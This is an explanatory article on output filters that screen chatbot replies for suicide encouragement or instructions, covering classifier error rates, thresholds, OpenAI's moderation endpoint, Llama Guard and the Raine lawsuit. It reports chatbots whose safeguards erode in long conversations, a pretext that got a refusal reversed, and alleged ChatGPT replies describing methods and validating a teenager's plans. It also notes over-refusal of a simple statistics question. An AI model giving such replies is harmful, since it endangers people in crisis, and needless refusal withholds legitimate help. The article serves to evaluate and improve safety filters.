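# Output filters that screen chatbot replies for suicide encouragement or instructions

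## How an output filter works and how its errors are measured

An output filter is a program that checks a chatbot's reply before the user sees it and can block or change it. The filter is separate from the language model that writes the reply. Companies use output filters to catch many kinds of harmful text. Filters for suicide and self-harm look for replies that encourage people to kill or injure themselves, or that explain how to do so.

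*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites data that up to one in eight US adolescents turn to chatbots for mental health support. Many people in crisis turn by default to a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, which has not been clinically validated for that use. In these conversations, a filter has to find a few harmful replies among a very large number of harmless ones, many of which use the same words.

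### From the model to the user

When a user asks a chatbot for help with, for example, a short story about a man whose brother died by suicide, the language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This text is only a candidate reply until the filter releases it. The application sends the candidate reply to the filter, sometimes with the user's message or the earlier conversation.

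Most filters are built around a classifier, a model that assigns text to a category, usually with a score. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector from IBM in which an encoder turns the text into lists of numbers that represent the words in their context. A small neural network finds patterns in those numbers, and a final function converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means stronger signs of self-harm content. Other developers use a guard model, a language model trained specifically to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, or they ask an ordinary language model for a written verdict.

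The application then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the story scores 0.2, the user receives the story. If it scores 0.7, the application intervenes, perhaps by showing a prepared text (a fallback message) instead.

Scoring a reply and deciding what to do about it are separate steps. In OneShield, the IBM framework that contains Zhang and Ren's detector, the detector only attaches a label, and another program, the policy manager, selects the action. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, describes a service that returns the model's reply along with scores for the user's input and the model's output. The scores don't change what the model writes or block the reply, so the developer has to write code that checks them before the reply is shown.

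Finally, the application logs the score and the decision, and staff can later check these records for misses and false alarms. These steps take time, so a product that displays each reply while the model is still writing it must either delay the text or check it in fragments.

### Why developers add a separate check

In safety training, developers adjust the model's internal parameters until it tends to decline certain requests and respond with care to users in distress. A system prompt consists of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Both methods rely on the model that writes the reply, so a failure in that model can make both ineffective.

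Such lapses happen, especially in long conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz report that OpenAI found its safeguards weakened over many turns, and that a user can gradually lead a model away from its rules. According to University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer*, the Montreal institute Mila built a small external guardrail for suicide-related replies because built-in controls tend to weaken with intensive use.

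An input filter is also external, but it reads what the user writes, so it can catch an explicit request for a method but not a harmful reply to a request that looks innocent. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report on an open output filter, lists several routes to a harmful reply that an input filter may miss: a conversation that escalates slowly, a role-play that drifts, or a web page with hidden instructions that the model draws on. In the report's example, a harmless question about the toxicity of pesticides leads, several paragraphs into the answer, to directions for making a poison.

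A dangerous request can also receive a kind refusal, which contains nothing to block. Lenin and colleagues therefore label each reply by its own content, regardless of how the request was labeled. A reply that opens with a refusal but then gives the procedure counts as unsafe.

Because the filter is a separate program, a developer can measure its errors on a fixed set of labelled replies and replace it without retraining the chatbot. However, its errors probably overlap with the chatbot's, because the harmful replies that a chatbot still produces after safety training are likely to be subtle, and subtle replies are also hard for a classifier to catch. A test set full of blunt examples will therefore make the chatbot and filter together look safer than they are.

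### What counts as a harmful reply

Law and industry define this content in similar ways. The UK's Online Safety Act, which Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) explains to online services, covers content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for suicide". The hazard list published by the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research bodies, includes replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse" suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

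A classifier trained mainly on encouragement can easily miss instructions, or the reverse, because the two can read very differently. Encouragement may contain no facts and sound warm, like a friend who respects a decision, while instructions may be clinical and show no ill will.

Some definitions, such as the one used by KORA, a benchmark for child safety, also include content that "inadequately responds to" suicide or self-injury. Such a reply may contain nothing harmful in itself and be inadequate only as a response to the message before it, so a filter that reads only the reply cannot detect the problem.

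These invented examples show the main kinds of reply:

| Kind of reply | Invented example | Should the filter act? |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | To a user who has announced a plan to die: "It sounds like the right choice for you." | Yes |
| Instructions | Any reply that explains how to carry out a method | Yes |
| Failure to respond | To a user who writes that nobody will miss him next week: "Great, I'll clear your calendar!" | Only under the wider definitions |
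| Prevention advice | "If you're worried about her, ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide." | No |
| News | "The county's suicide rate fell for the third year in a row." | No |
| Fiction | "Years after his brother's suicide, Tom still carried the spare key." | No |
| Grief | "Many people who lose a sister to suicide feel anger as well as sorrow." | No |
| Support | "You said you've been thinking about suicide. I'm glad you told me. Is anyone with you?" | No |

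Five of the eight replies are permitted, but all five contain the word "suicide", so a filter that looked for that word would block them all. Losing the supportive reply would be the worst of these errors. Keyword matching is therefore close to useless here. Lenin and colleagues distinguish permitted from prohibited replies by how specific and usable they are and by the direction of their intent. OpenAI warns its customers that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

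A category's wording also affects how much permitted text a filter blocks. OpenAI's general self-harm category includes content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and depiction covers a good deal of fiction and journalism. A narrower category covers encouragement and instructions, so a developer who uses it to block replies will stop less permitted text than one who uses the general category. A third category covers speakers who express an intention to harm themselves, which fits a user's message better than a chatbot's reply.

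Any definition leaves some borderline cases. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024), a study of online posts, places posts that may comfort one reader and endanger another in a grey area between harmful and preventive material. *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) separates stories of coping, which may protect readers (the Papageno effect), from reports of individual deaths, which may prompt imitation (the Werther effect). A news summary can therefore be permitted but still be unsafe for some readers. Ofcom adds that posts about recovery can meet the legal definition even when the author means well, for instance if they describe methods. All three sources deal with posts for a general audience. Context matters more for a chatbot's reply, because it goes to one person, who may have just written how they feel.

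### What the application can do with a flagged reply

The simplest action is blocking, in which the application discards the reply and shows a fallback message, often with a helpline number. Replacement instead supplies a new answer that fits the conversation. If part of the reply is already on screen, the application can stop there and replace only the rest. The application can also have the model regenerate the reply under stricter instructions and then check it again, but this takes longer and the new reply may also fail the check.

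Appending leaves the reply in place and adds help to it. Anthropic does something similar in its chatbot Claude, though mainly in response to the user's messages. When automated systems detect signs of suicidal thoughts, the application displays a banner with crisis services. The banner can also appear when a user is writing fiction about suicide or wants to help someone else. Blocking the reply would be plainly wrong in those cases, but showing a banner does little harm.

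The last option is to pass the conversation to a person. Human review is slow compared with a chat, so it is better for finding errors afterwards than for holding back a reply. Saltz and Leibowicz, who surveyed the large AI companies in early 2026, knew of none that connected users at risk of suicide directly to human support.

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what the filter does with a flagged reply. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), a study of a clinical question-answering system, tunes one predictor both to withhold answers and to warn users. Its threshold for withholding answers is strict and produced only three false alarms in the whole test set. Its threshold for warnings allows many more, since an unnecessary warning is less of a problem for the user than a lost answer. A suicide filter can likewise show a banner at a score of 0.4, for example, and block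 the reply only at 0.9.

*Output guardrails*, a design record for the UK government's chatbot GOV.UK Chat, calls for particular attention to false alarms because they limit what the service can do. The consequences can be more serious in conversations about suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in crisis may itself do harm. They also cite a RAND study in which Google's Gemini declined to say how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. The effect on the user is the same whether a filter or the model's own training produced such a refusal, and an outside tester cannot easily tell which did.

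### Counting the mistakes

A filter can make two kinds of error. It can release a harmful reply (a miss) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm). Four quantities describe how often this happens:

- Recall is the share of harmful replies that the filter catches.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged replies that are in fact harmful.
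- The base rate is the share of all replies that are harmful before any filtering.

Recall and the false alarm rate describe the filter's behaviour on harmful and harmless text taken separately. Precision also depends on how much of each the filter meets. If *r* is recall, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Many papers report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 depends on the base rate because precision does, so a score from a test set that is half harmful is a poor estimate of the score in a product where harmful replies are rare.

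Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter has a recall of 90%. It catches 90 of the harmful replies and misses 10. The false alarm rate determines how many of the 999,900 harmless replies the filter also flags.

| False alarm rate (invented) | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | about 0.9% |
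| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, more than 99 of every 100 flags here are wrong. At 0.01%, slightly more than half of flags are still wrong. If 1% of replies were harmful, as might happen in a service that screens only conversations already marked as worrying, the same filter's precision would rise to about 48% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

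*ConformalGuard* (2026) does the same calculation for phishing emails. A security team receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, and uses a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The classifier sends analysts about 500 legitimate emails a day, slightly more than the 450 phishing emails it catches. At realistic base rates, the reviewers' workload depends mainly on the false alarm rate and hardly at all on recall.

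Zhang and Ren measured the effect on a real self-harm detector. They trained it on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers. On a test set from the same source, it had 98.1% precision and 96.0% recall. They then ran it on 6,000 answers from language models on an IBM platform, and precision fell to 12.7% and recall to 62.5%. Those percentages correspond to catching 10 of 16 harmful answers and raising 69 false alarms.

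The detector's accuracy on those answers, the share of all its decisions that were right, was still 98.75%. But accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare, since a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 99.7% on the same answers.

The base rate explains most of the fall in precision, since the false alarm rate was lower on the model answers (1.15%) than on the Reddit posts (1.77%). The base rate cannot explain the fall in recall. Zhang and Ren suspected that machine-written text differs from the human posts in the training data, and they tested this by having another model paraphrase the Reddit posts. The meaning stayed nearly the same by their similarity measure, yet recall dropped from 96.0% to 69.9%.

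To fix this, they collected the detector's false alarms from IBM's own logs of prompts and replies, had people check them, and retrained the detector with these texts as a third, neutral class. On a sample of 20,000 log entries, the retrained detector caught 83 of the 89 harmful ones, up from 32 (recall rose from 36.0% to 93.3%), and its false alarms fell from 74 to 18 (precision rose from 30.2% to 82.2%). The new training examples came from the same logs as the sample, so the gain may be smaller in other products. The annotators had also kept only entries on which all five agreed, which leaves out the ambiguous cases where a filter struggles most.

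### Moving the threshold

A developer who wants fewer misses can lower the threshold. Suppose two harmful replies score 0.92 and 0.55, and a gentle message about grief scores 0.61. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter catches one harmful reply and releases the grief message. At 0.5, it catches both harmful replies but also blocks the grief message. No threshold classifies all three correctly, because the grief message scores between the two harmful replies, so getting all three right would require a better classifier.

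Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, measured this trade-off on 1,040 harmful and 3,298 safe replies across many kinds of harm. Their classifier caught 93.2% of harmful replies with the threshold set to flag 5% of safe ones, and 97.5% with a lower threshold that flagged 10%. Lowering the threshold caught 45 more harmful replies and added about 165 false alarms, which looks reasonable when nearly a quarter of the replies are harmful, as in that test. In the invented stream of a million replies, where harmful replies are much rarer, the same change would catch about four more harmful replies and flag some 50,000 more harmless ones.

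For self-harm alone, the classifier caught 69 of 74 harmful replies at the 5% limit, while its best rival caught 38. The gap is wide, but the sample is small enough that each reply changes the result by more than a percentage point. Ovalle and colleagues designed the classifier for reviewing stored conversations, where a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. At the same limit, a live filter could block one harmless reply in twenty, which is too many for most products.

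Live filters need far lower false alarm rates, and recall can drop sharply at those rates, so a recall figure means little without the false alarm rate at which it was measured. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compares a safety classifier with and without written reasoning before its verdict. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it reduced recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. Ovalle and colleagues saw a similar pattern and suggest that it occurs because reasoning models tend to give scores very near 0 or 1, which leaves little room for a threshold to separate doubtful cases from clear ones.

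Developers can choose the threshold in several ways, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two. The first maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false alarm rate. The index gives a percentage point of each equal weight. This suits rare harm poorly, because in the invented stream one point of recall is a single reply and one point of false alarms is about 10,000. The second method sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the filter misses none of them. A new harmful reply can still score lower, and one unusually low score in the sample lowers the threshold for every reply.

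A threshold can also become less suitable after it is set. *ConformalGuard* points out that the false alarm rate in use may differ from the rate on the developers' tuning data, and proposes a statistical method that controls the rate in advance, provided that new messages resemble the calibration sample. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds using their own labelled conversations. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model that produces its moderation service's scores, so a threshold that a customer chose for one version may not suit the next. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content that it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity, and wrote that it was tuning the thresholds.

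Sometimes the filter returns no score, for example because a server is overloaded. OpenAI's service then returns an error instead, and the developer must decide in advance what the application does next. A fail-closed design treats the error as a reason to block the reply or add caution. OpenAI's sample code does this by halting when it meets an error. Because harmful replies are rare, blocking after every error would mostly withhold harmless ones. If the check failed at random on 0.5% of the million invented replies, blocking would withhold 5,000 of them, with only about a 39% chance that any was harmful. The case for blocking is stronger if errors cluster in long conversations, where the model's own safeguards are weakest. A milder version releases the reply with a helpline notice attached, so users still receive the harmless replies, along with the rare harmful one.

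## OpenAI's moderation endpoint and other general-purpose classifiers

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service that checks for harmful content. A developer's program sends it text or images and receives scores for 13 kinds of harm. OpenAI launched the service in 2022. The current model dates from September 2024 and builds on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). Grammarly uses the service to screen its writing assistant's output.

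### The three self-harm categories

Three of the 13 categories concern self-harm, and each of them covers suicide, cutting and eating disorders together.

| Category | OpenAI's definition | Whose words it mainly describes |
|---|---|---|
| self-harm | Content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | Either side's |
| self-harm/intent | Content in which "the speaker expresses that they are engaging or intend to engage in" such acts | The user's |
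| self-harm/instructions | Content that "encourages performing acts of self-harm" or "gives instructions or advice on how to commit such acts" | The chatbot's |

The instructions category also covers encouragement, so it is the most useful of the three for checking a chatbot's output. Its score doesn't show which of the two the classifier found.

A high intent score on a user's message is a good reason to show a helpline or to check the reply more strictly. The same score on a reply often means only that the chatbot is speaking as a character in a story. One exception is a farewell letter that the chatbot drafts for the user. The intent category fits the letter because it is in the user's voice, and an application that ignored intent scores on replies could miss it.

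None of the three self-harm categories covers a reply that misses a user's warning signs. A cheerful answer to a veiled goodbye, for example, should score low on all three because it neither depicts nor encourages self-harm.

### What the developer receives

For each passage, the service returns an overall flag (true or false), a flag for each category, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In OpenAI's sample result for a frame from a war film, violence scores 0.86, graphic violence 0.38 and self-harm 0.001. Only the violence category is flagged, but that makes the overall flag true. A suicide filter therefore needs the scores for the individual categories, because blocking every reply with a true overall flag would also withhold replies flagged for violence, sexual content or any other category.

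Since 2024 the scores have been calibrated, so about 80% of passages with a score of 0.8 should violate the policy. OpenAI told developers in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* that thresholds should then carry over from one model to the next with little change, but in its current guide it warns that they may need adjusting. Calibration also depends on the mix of text, so if harmful replies are much rarer in a product than in the data OpenAI used, a score of 0.8 will probably overstate the risk. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, also cite scores of this kind in their complaint against OpenAI.

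A developer can send the service any text, or can request scores along with a reply from one of OpenAI's models. The second option returns separate results for the user's input and the model's reply. If a user writes that they plan to die, the input might score 0.93 for intent, but the model still generates its reply. The application might then show a reply that scores 0.04 for instructions, along with a helpline number, and withhold one that scores 0.71. The developer has to write these rules into the application's code.

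OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation scores as signals and not to block replies automatically. Refusals can trigger a flag because they usually name what they are refusing. Supportive replies can too, because they often repeat what the user has disclosed. A classifier that relies heavily on a few words will misclassify these replies as harmful.

There is evidence that OpenAI's original classifier relied on a few words. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it and reports a test that deleted words from training examples for as long as the harm score stayed above 0.8. The examples shrank from an average of 722 characters to 16, or about three words. Roughly 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe terms, so the classifier had learned sensible cues, but a kind reply about suicide can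 contain the same terms. The 2024 model may handle context better.

### How OpenAI built the classifier

Harmful examples were hard to find. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, or about four in every 10,000, and they knew of few public datasets on the subject.

OpenAI's researchers first had GPT-3, an earlier model, write examples from templates. One template was for a forum post in which a teenager describes a friend's self-harm without using the term "self-harm". So the first self-harm examples included stories about people in distress, which are quite different from a chatbot's replies to such people.

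OpenAI then collected real text through active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample of text from OpenAI's customers. Annotators labeled some passages picked at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. OpenAI retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process. In a test of the method, self-harm made up 1.85% of the passages chosen this way, compared with 0.09% of those chosen at random.

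The training data also contained labelling errors. To find them, the team periodically split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to check the labels in the other half. Auditors then reviewed a sample of the labels that differed from the models' predictions. If they found that more than 30% of the sample was wrong, annotators relabelled all the passages where the label and prediction differed.

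OpenAI's 2022 classifier had a single self-harm category, for graphic descriptions and expressions of support. By December 2023, OpenAI had added separate categories for intent and instructions.

### The published results

OpenAI measures the classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold from 1 down to 0, and the area under it is approximately

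$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \sum_{k} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

where $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and recall with the threshold at the *k*-th highest score, and $R_0 = 0$.

Suppose a test contains five replies, and the two harmful ones have the highest and third-highest scores. Flagging only the top reply gives a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1. Flagging the top three raises recall to 1 and lowers precision to two thirds. The AUPRC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1. In a large test, random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful texts, so a classifier's AUPRC tends to be lower where harm is rarer.

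OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an AUPRC of 0.841 for self-harm, 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The document is dated June 2, 2026, but OpenAI ran the tests when it released the model in September 2024. The tests cover only text and use a public 2022 test set that OpenAI compiled from web pages and model-generated text.

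The instructions category, which matters most for a chatbot's reply, has the lowest result of the three and the second-lowest of all 13. This may be partly because instructions are rare in the test set. A developer also can't work out from 0.673 how many harmful replies the filter would miss at a false alarm rate of, say, 0.1%, because AUPRC summarises all thresholds, including many that no live product could use.

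Results on public text can also be a poor guide to results in a product. Markov and colleagues trained one version of the classifier on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on text from OpenAI's customers, where its AUPRC for self-harm was 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this only to 0.086, but then adding 60,000 labelled samples of customer text raised it to 0.621. On the public test set, the 2022 classifier scored 0.807.

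### Llama Guard and the written policy

A developer who disagrees with one of OpenAI's definitions can change the threshold but not the definition. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, instead takes the definitions as part of its input. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) built it from a small version of Llama 2. They labelled about 14,000 prompts and replies, trained the model on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing.

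Llama Guard's input has four parts: a written policy, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model then generates "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it adds the code of the violated category. The probability of the first word serves as a score, so a developer can still set a threshold. To make the model follow the policy it receives, the team removed the violated category from the policy in some training examples and changed their label to "safe".

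Inan and colleagues separated the two judging tasks because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly provide it. Their self-harm policy is also stricter than OpenAI's. Once a user expresses an intention to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources counts as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". OpenAI's classifier may also flag a kind reply, but that would be a mistake. Developers can rewrite Inan and colleagues' policy, but their classifier was trained on the original wording, which may still influence its verdicts.

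On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.943 for self-harm replies, compared with 0.666 for OpenAI's service. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard had 91% precision and 75% recall, while OpenAI's service had 21% precision and 88% recall. These figures probably overstate Llama Guard's advantage, because the labels follow Meta's policy and a harmless reply that OpenAI's service flagged for another reason, such as violence, seems to have counted as a false alarm. The test also included only about two dozen self-harm replies.

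On OpenAI's test set, which follows OpenAI's definitions and covers all categories, the order was reversed, with OpenAI's service scoring 0.856 and Llama Guard 0.847. Llama Guard reached 0.872 when its input also included a few examples for each category. Each classifier did better under its own maker's definitions, so a developer should test both on replies labelled under the product's own rules.

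*RSafe* (2025), a paper on a rival guard model, reports that a later version, Llama Guard 3, had a false alarm rate of 4.0% on Meta's internal English tests. That figure covers all kinds of harm. At that rate, the model would flag about 40,000 harmless replies in the hypothetical stream of a million.

### OneShield and training on human distress

IBM's OneShield uses a small, separate detector for each risk. The detectors run in parallel, so the whole check takes only as long as the slowest one. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines self-harm in the same words as OpenAI's general category and applies one detector, the same one that Zhang and Ren retrained, to both prompts and replies.

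DeLuca and colleagues report 96.0% precision and 96.9% recall for the retrained detector on a test set drawn from the same sources as its training data. They also tested it on material that volunteers had submitted to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models. On the submitted answers, it caught every harmful answer and had a false alarm rate of 0.18%, but its precision was 35.3% because harmful answers were rare. The percentages are consistent with as few as six harmful answers, so the perfect recall is weak evidence that the detector rarely misses them.

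Part of the detector's training data still consists of posts from the Reddit forum about suicide. These posts are usually in the first person and describe pain, hopelessness or a plan. A harmful chatbot reply usually addresses someone else, and it may be well organised and show no sign of distress. A detector that has learned to recognise distress can therefore miss a harmful reply, or flag a supportive one that reflects the user's feelings back to them.

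Another difficulty is that the labels in the forum data show only whether a post came from the suicide forum or the one for teenagers, so a detector can do well by telling the forums apart, without learning what would harm a reader. Style also affects detection. Inan and colleagues note that text from language models differs from human text in style and length, which fits the loss of recall that Zhang and Ren measured on paraphrased posts.

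Encouragement is probably the hardest case, because a sentence such as "It sounds like the right choice for you" is dangerous only in reply to certain messages. Training a detector on more posts by distressed people won't help if it receives the sentence without the message it answers.

### Newer independent tests

The more recent test closest to an output filter's task comes from Google. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated detailed questions about self-harm and put them to four unnamed chatbots. A language model rated 10% to 25% of each chatbot's replies as harmful or risky. Three unnamed guard models, given the same questions and replies, flagged 0.6% to 4.2% of them.

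Some of this gap comes from how risk was defined, since the rater could mark a reply as risky merely for leaving out sources of help. The rater also made mistakes. Human reviewers disagreed with about 9% of a sample of 700 ratings, some of which were for medical questions. Even so, Rashid and colleagues suspect that the guard models recognise explicit content but miss subtler cases. One guard model passed 56% of the new questions as safe, compared with 14% of questions from an older set written by people.

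*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's service on users' messages instead of replies. Among 1,800 simulated messages, half of them describing a crisis, the service caught 41.9% of the crises and raised one false alarm. On 794 messages from a dataset by the chipmaker NVIDIA, it caught 88.2% of the crises, with a false alarm rate of about 10%. Most of the researchers work for Verily, a health company that built a competing filter, and the crises they tested for included neglect and psychosis, for which OpenAI has no category. The results are therefore a poor way to rank the two products, but they show how much one classifier's recall can vary between test sets.

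*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested moderation classifiers on 258 transcripts of human-to-human counselling, 104 of them of low quality. OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught 9% of the harmful material, Google's ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 3 34%. But Llama Guard 3 flagged harmless material almost as often, so it did barely better than chance. About 90% of its flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial guidance and so includes much of what counsellors normally say.

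The harm in these transcripts included dismissive and aggressive remarks, which general-purpose classifiers are not designed to find, so the low recall doesn't measure how well they detect encouragement of suicide. The low recall does show that a chatbot for emotional support can do a good deal of harm without triggering these classifiers. Kim and colleagues also trained a small model on answers to mental health questions, and it caught 51% of the harmful material, more than any of the general services. Mila's guardrail for suicide-related replies has a narrower scope than that model.

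## ChatGPT's reply blocking and the Raine lawsuit

Outside developers who use OpenAI's moderation endpoint decide what happens to a flagged reply, but in ChatGPT, OpenAI makes that decision itself. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT automatically blocks replies that classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training. The protections are stronger for minors and for people who aren't logged in.

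On the same day, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide that April. His parents allege that the company's moderation system flagged hundreds of messages in his conversations with ChatGPT but never stopped a conversation.

### What ChatGPT blocks

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to answer people in distress with empathy. The filter is meant to catch replies that break the rules taught in this training. A reply that the rules permit should pass, even if it is unsuitable for the person reading it. If OpenAI loosens the rules, the filter may also let more through.

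In its post, OpenAI doesn't give the filter's thresholds or error rates, or say how much of the conversation the classifiers process. Tuning the thresholds, OpenAI's remedy for missed replies, can catch replies that score just below the threshold but not those that score close to zero.

Long conversations are another weak point. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. An output filter is most useful at that stage, because the model is more likely to write something harmful. But a harmful reply may look harmless to a filter that checks only the latest exchange and not what the user disclosed earlier.

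### The flagged messages

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, became his closest confidant over the following months. They allege that it gave him detailed information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell letter. The complaint quotes many of the chats, but the allegations have not been tested at trial.

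According to the Raines, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 scored above 90%. The other 196 scored 50% or less, so the threshold for flagging was apparently below 50%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

The complaint leaves unclear whether the 377 messages include ChatGPT's replies or only Adam's own messages. The Raines allege that the system analysed "every message and uploaded image", which would include the replies. But they also describe the technology as a way to identify users at risk, which suggests a focus on what Adam wrote.

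The Raines allege that the scoring took place in real time, but they don't explain in the complaint how they obtained the scores. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the same figures from the original complaint, which the parents filed before they could have used the lawsuit to demand OpenAI's internal records. They already had the chats, which they had found on Adam's devices, and they attribute one of the scores to OpenAI's Moderation API, which any developer can use. Their lawyers may therefore have produced some or all of the scores later by running the chats through that API. In that case, the figures would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what ChatGPT's own system recorded at the time.

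The Raines say the Moderation API gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations. They point out that months of conversation had made the picture's meaning clear. A classifier that received only the picture had none of that history, although 0% looks like a serious miss even for the picture alone.

It is also unclear whether Adam had the extra protections that OpenAI says it applies when it knows a user is under 18. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details from earlier chats, had recorded that Adam was 16. But a note in the chatbot's memory doesn't necessarily reach the program that sets the filter's threshold.

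### Detecting, blocking and ending

Detecting risk in a user's message is separate from blocking a reply, because a kind answer to someone who plans to die should still get through. If the reply describes a method, the application can block it and continue the conversation with a safer answer. Ending the conversation is a much bigger step, because the user also loses any later supportive replies.

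The Raines allege that the system detected the risk many times and never ended a conversation, but their figures don't show whether ChatGPT blocked any individual replies. Some of the 377 flagged messages may have been Adam's, and others may have been supportive replies that repeated what he had disclosed, so the count doesn't measure how many harmful replies a filter should have stopped.

In their complaint, the Raines also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam's 213. These presumably include replies that name a suicide hotline, so the total shows very little about how many replies were harmful.

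The quoted replies are better evidence about blocking. If the quotations are accurate, Adam received replies describing methods and replies validating his plans. A working filter should have withheld at least the descriptions of methods, so either the classifiers scored these replies too low or no filter was checking them at the time. OpenAI's post doesn't give the date blocking began.

In one exchange, ChatGPT resisted a request and offered crisis resources, then answered when Adam gave an innocent reason for asking. This is a hard case for a single-turn filter because the last message and reply contain the innocent reason but not the months of disclosures before it.

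The Raines argue that ChatGPT should have ended such conversations and directed Adam to real help. Saltz and Leibowicz are concerned that cutting off a person in crisis may itself do harm, which counts against ending these conversations by default. Blocking only the harmful replies would keep the conversation open, but the chatbot would then have to write a safe reply in the same long conversation where it had just written a harmful one.

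### The comparison with copyrighted material

The Raines also argue that OpenAI already had the means to intervene. ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics or the full text of a book. When Adam asked for an image of a public figure, it refused because the image would violate OpenAI's content policy. The Raines allege that OpenAI "chose not to deploy" such measures for conversations about suicide.

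These examples show that ChatGPT can refuse a request, but not that it can end a conversation, since it invited Adam to ask for something else after refusing the image. The refusals may not have come from an output filter, because safety training can produce the same behavior. The Raines themselves cite OpenAI's description of that training in a copyright case.

Copyrighted text is probably also easier to detect, because a program can compare a reply with the original book or song. A harmful reply about suicide has no original to match and may be harmful only to a particular reader. A mistaken refusal is also less serious when the user only wanted lyrics.

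The comparison is more convincing for explicit requests about methods, which are fairly easy to recognise. If ChatGPT can reliably decline to reproduce a song, it is reasonable to ask why it didn't reliably decline those requests. OpenAI's August post also conflicts with the claim that the company chose not to intervene at all, because it describes automatic blocking of replies that breach safety training. Both accounts could be true if the blocking existed but missed the replies Adam received, or if OpenAI added it later.

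### Whether OpenAI relaxed its safeguards

In the amended complaint, the Raines added a claim that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on suicide and self-harm before Adam died. They quote three versions of the rules. The later two come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave.

| Date | Rule on suicide and self-harm, as quoted in the complaint |
|---|---|
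| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| May 2024 | Help users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, but do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Keep the supportive approach and do not "encourage or enable self-harm"; the topic is no longer on the list of disallowed content and comes under "risky situations" |

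The Raines allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged. They say Adam's use rose after the February change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing fits their claim but is weak evidence for it, because his distress was growing over the same months and could also explain the increase.

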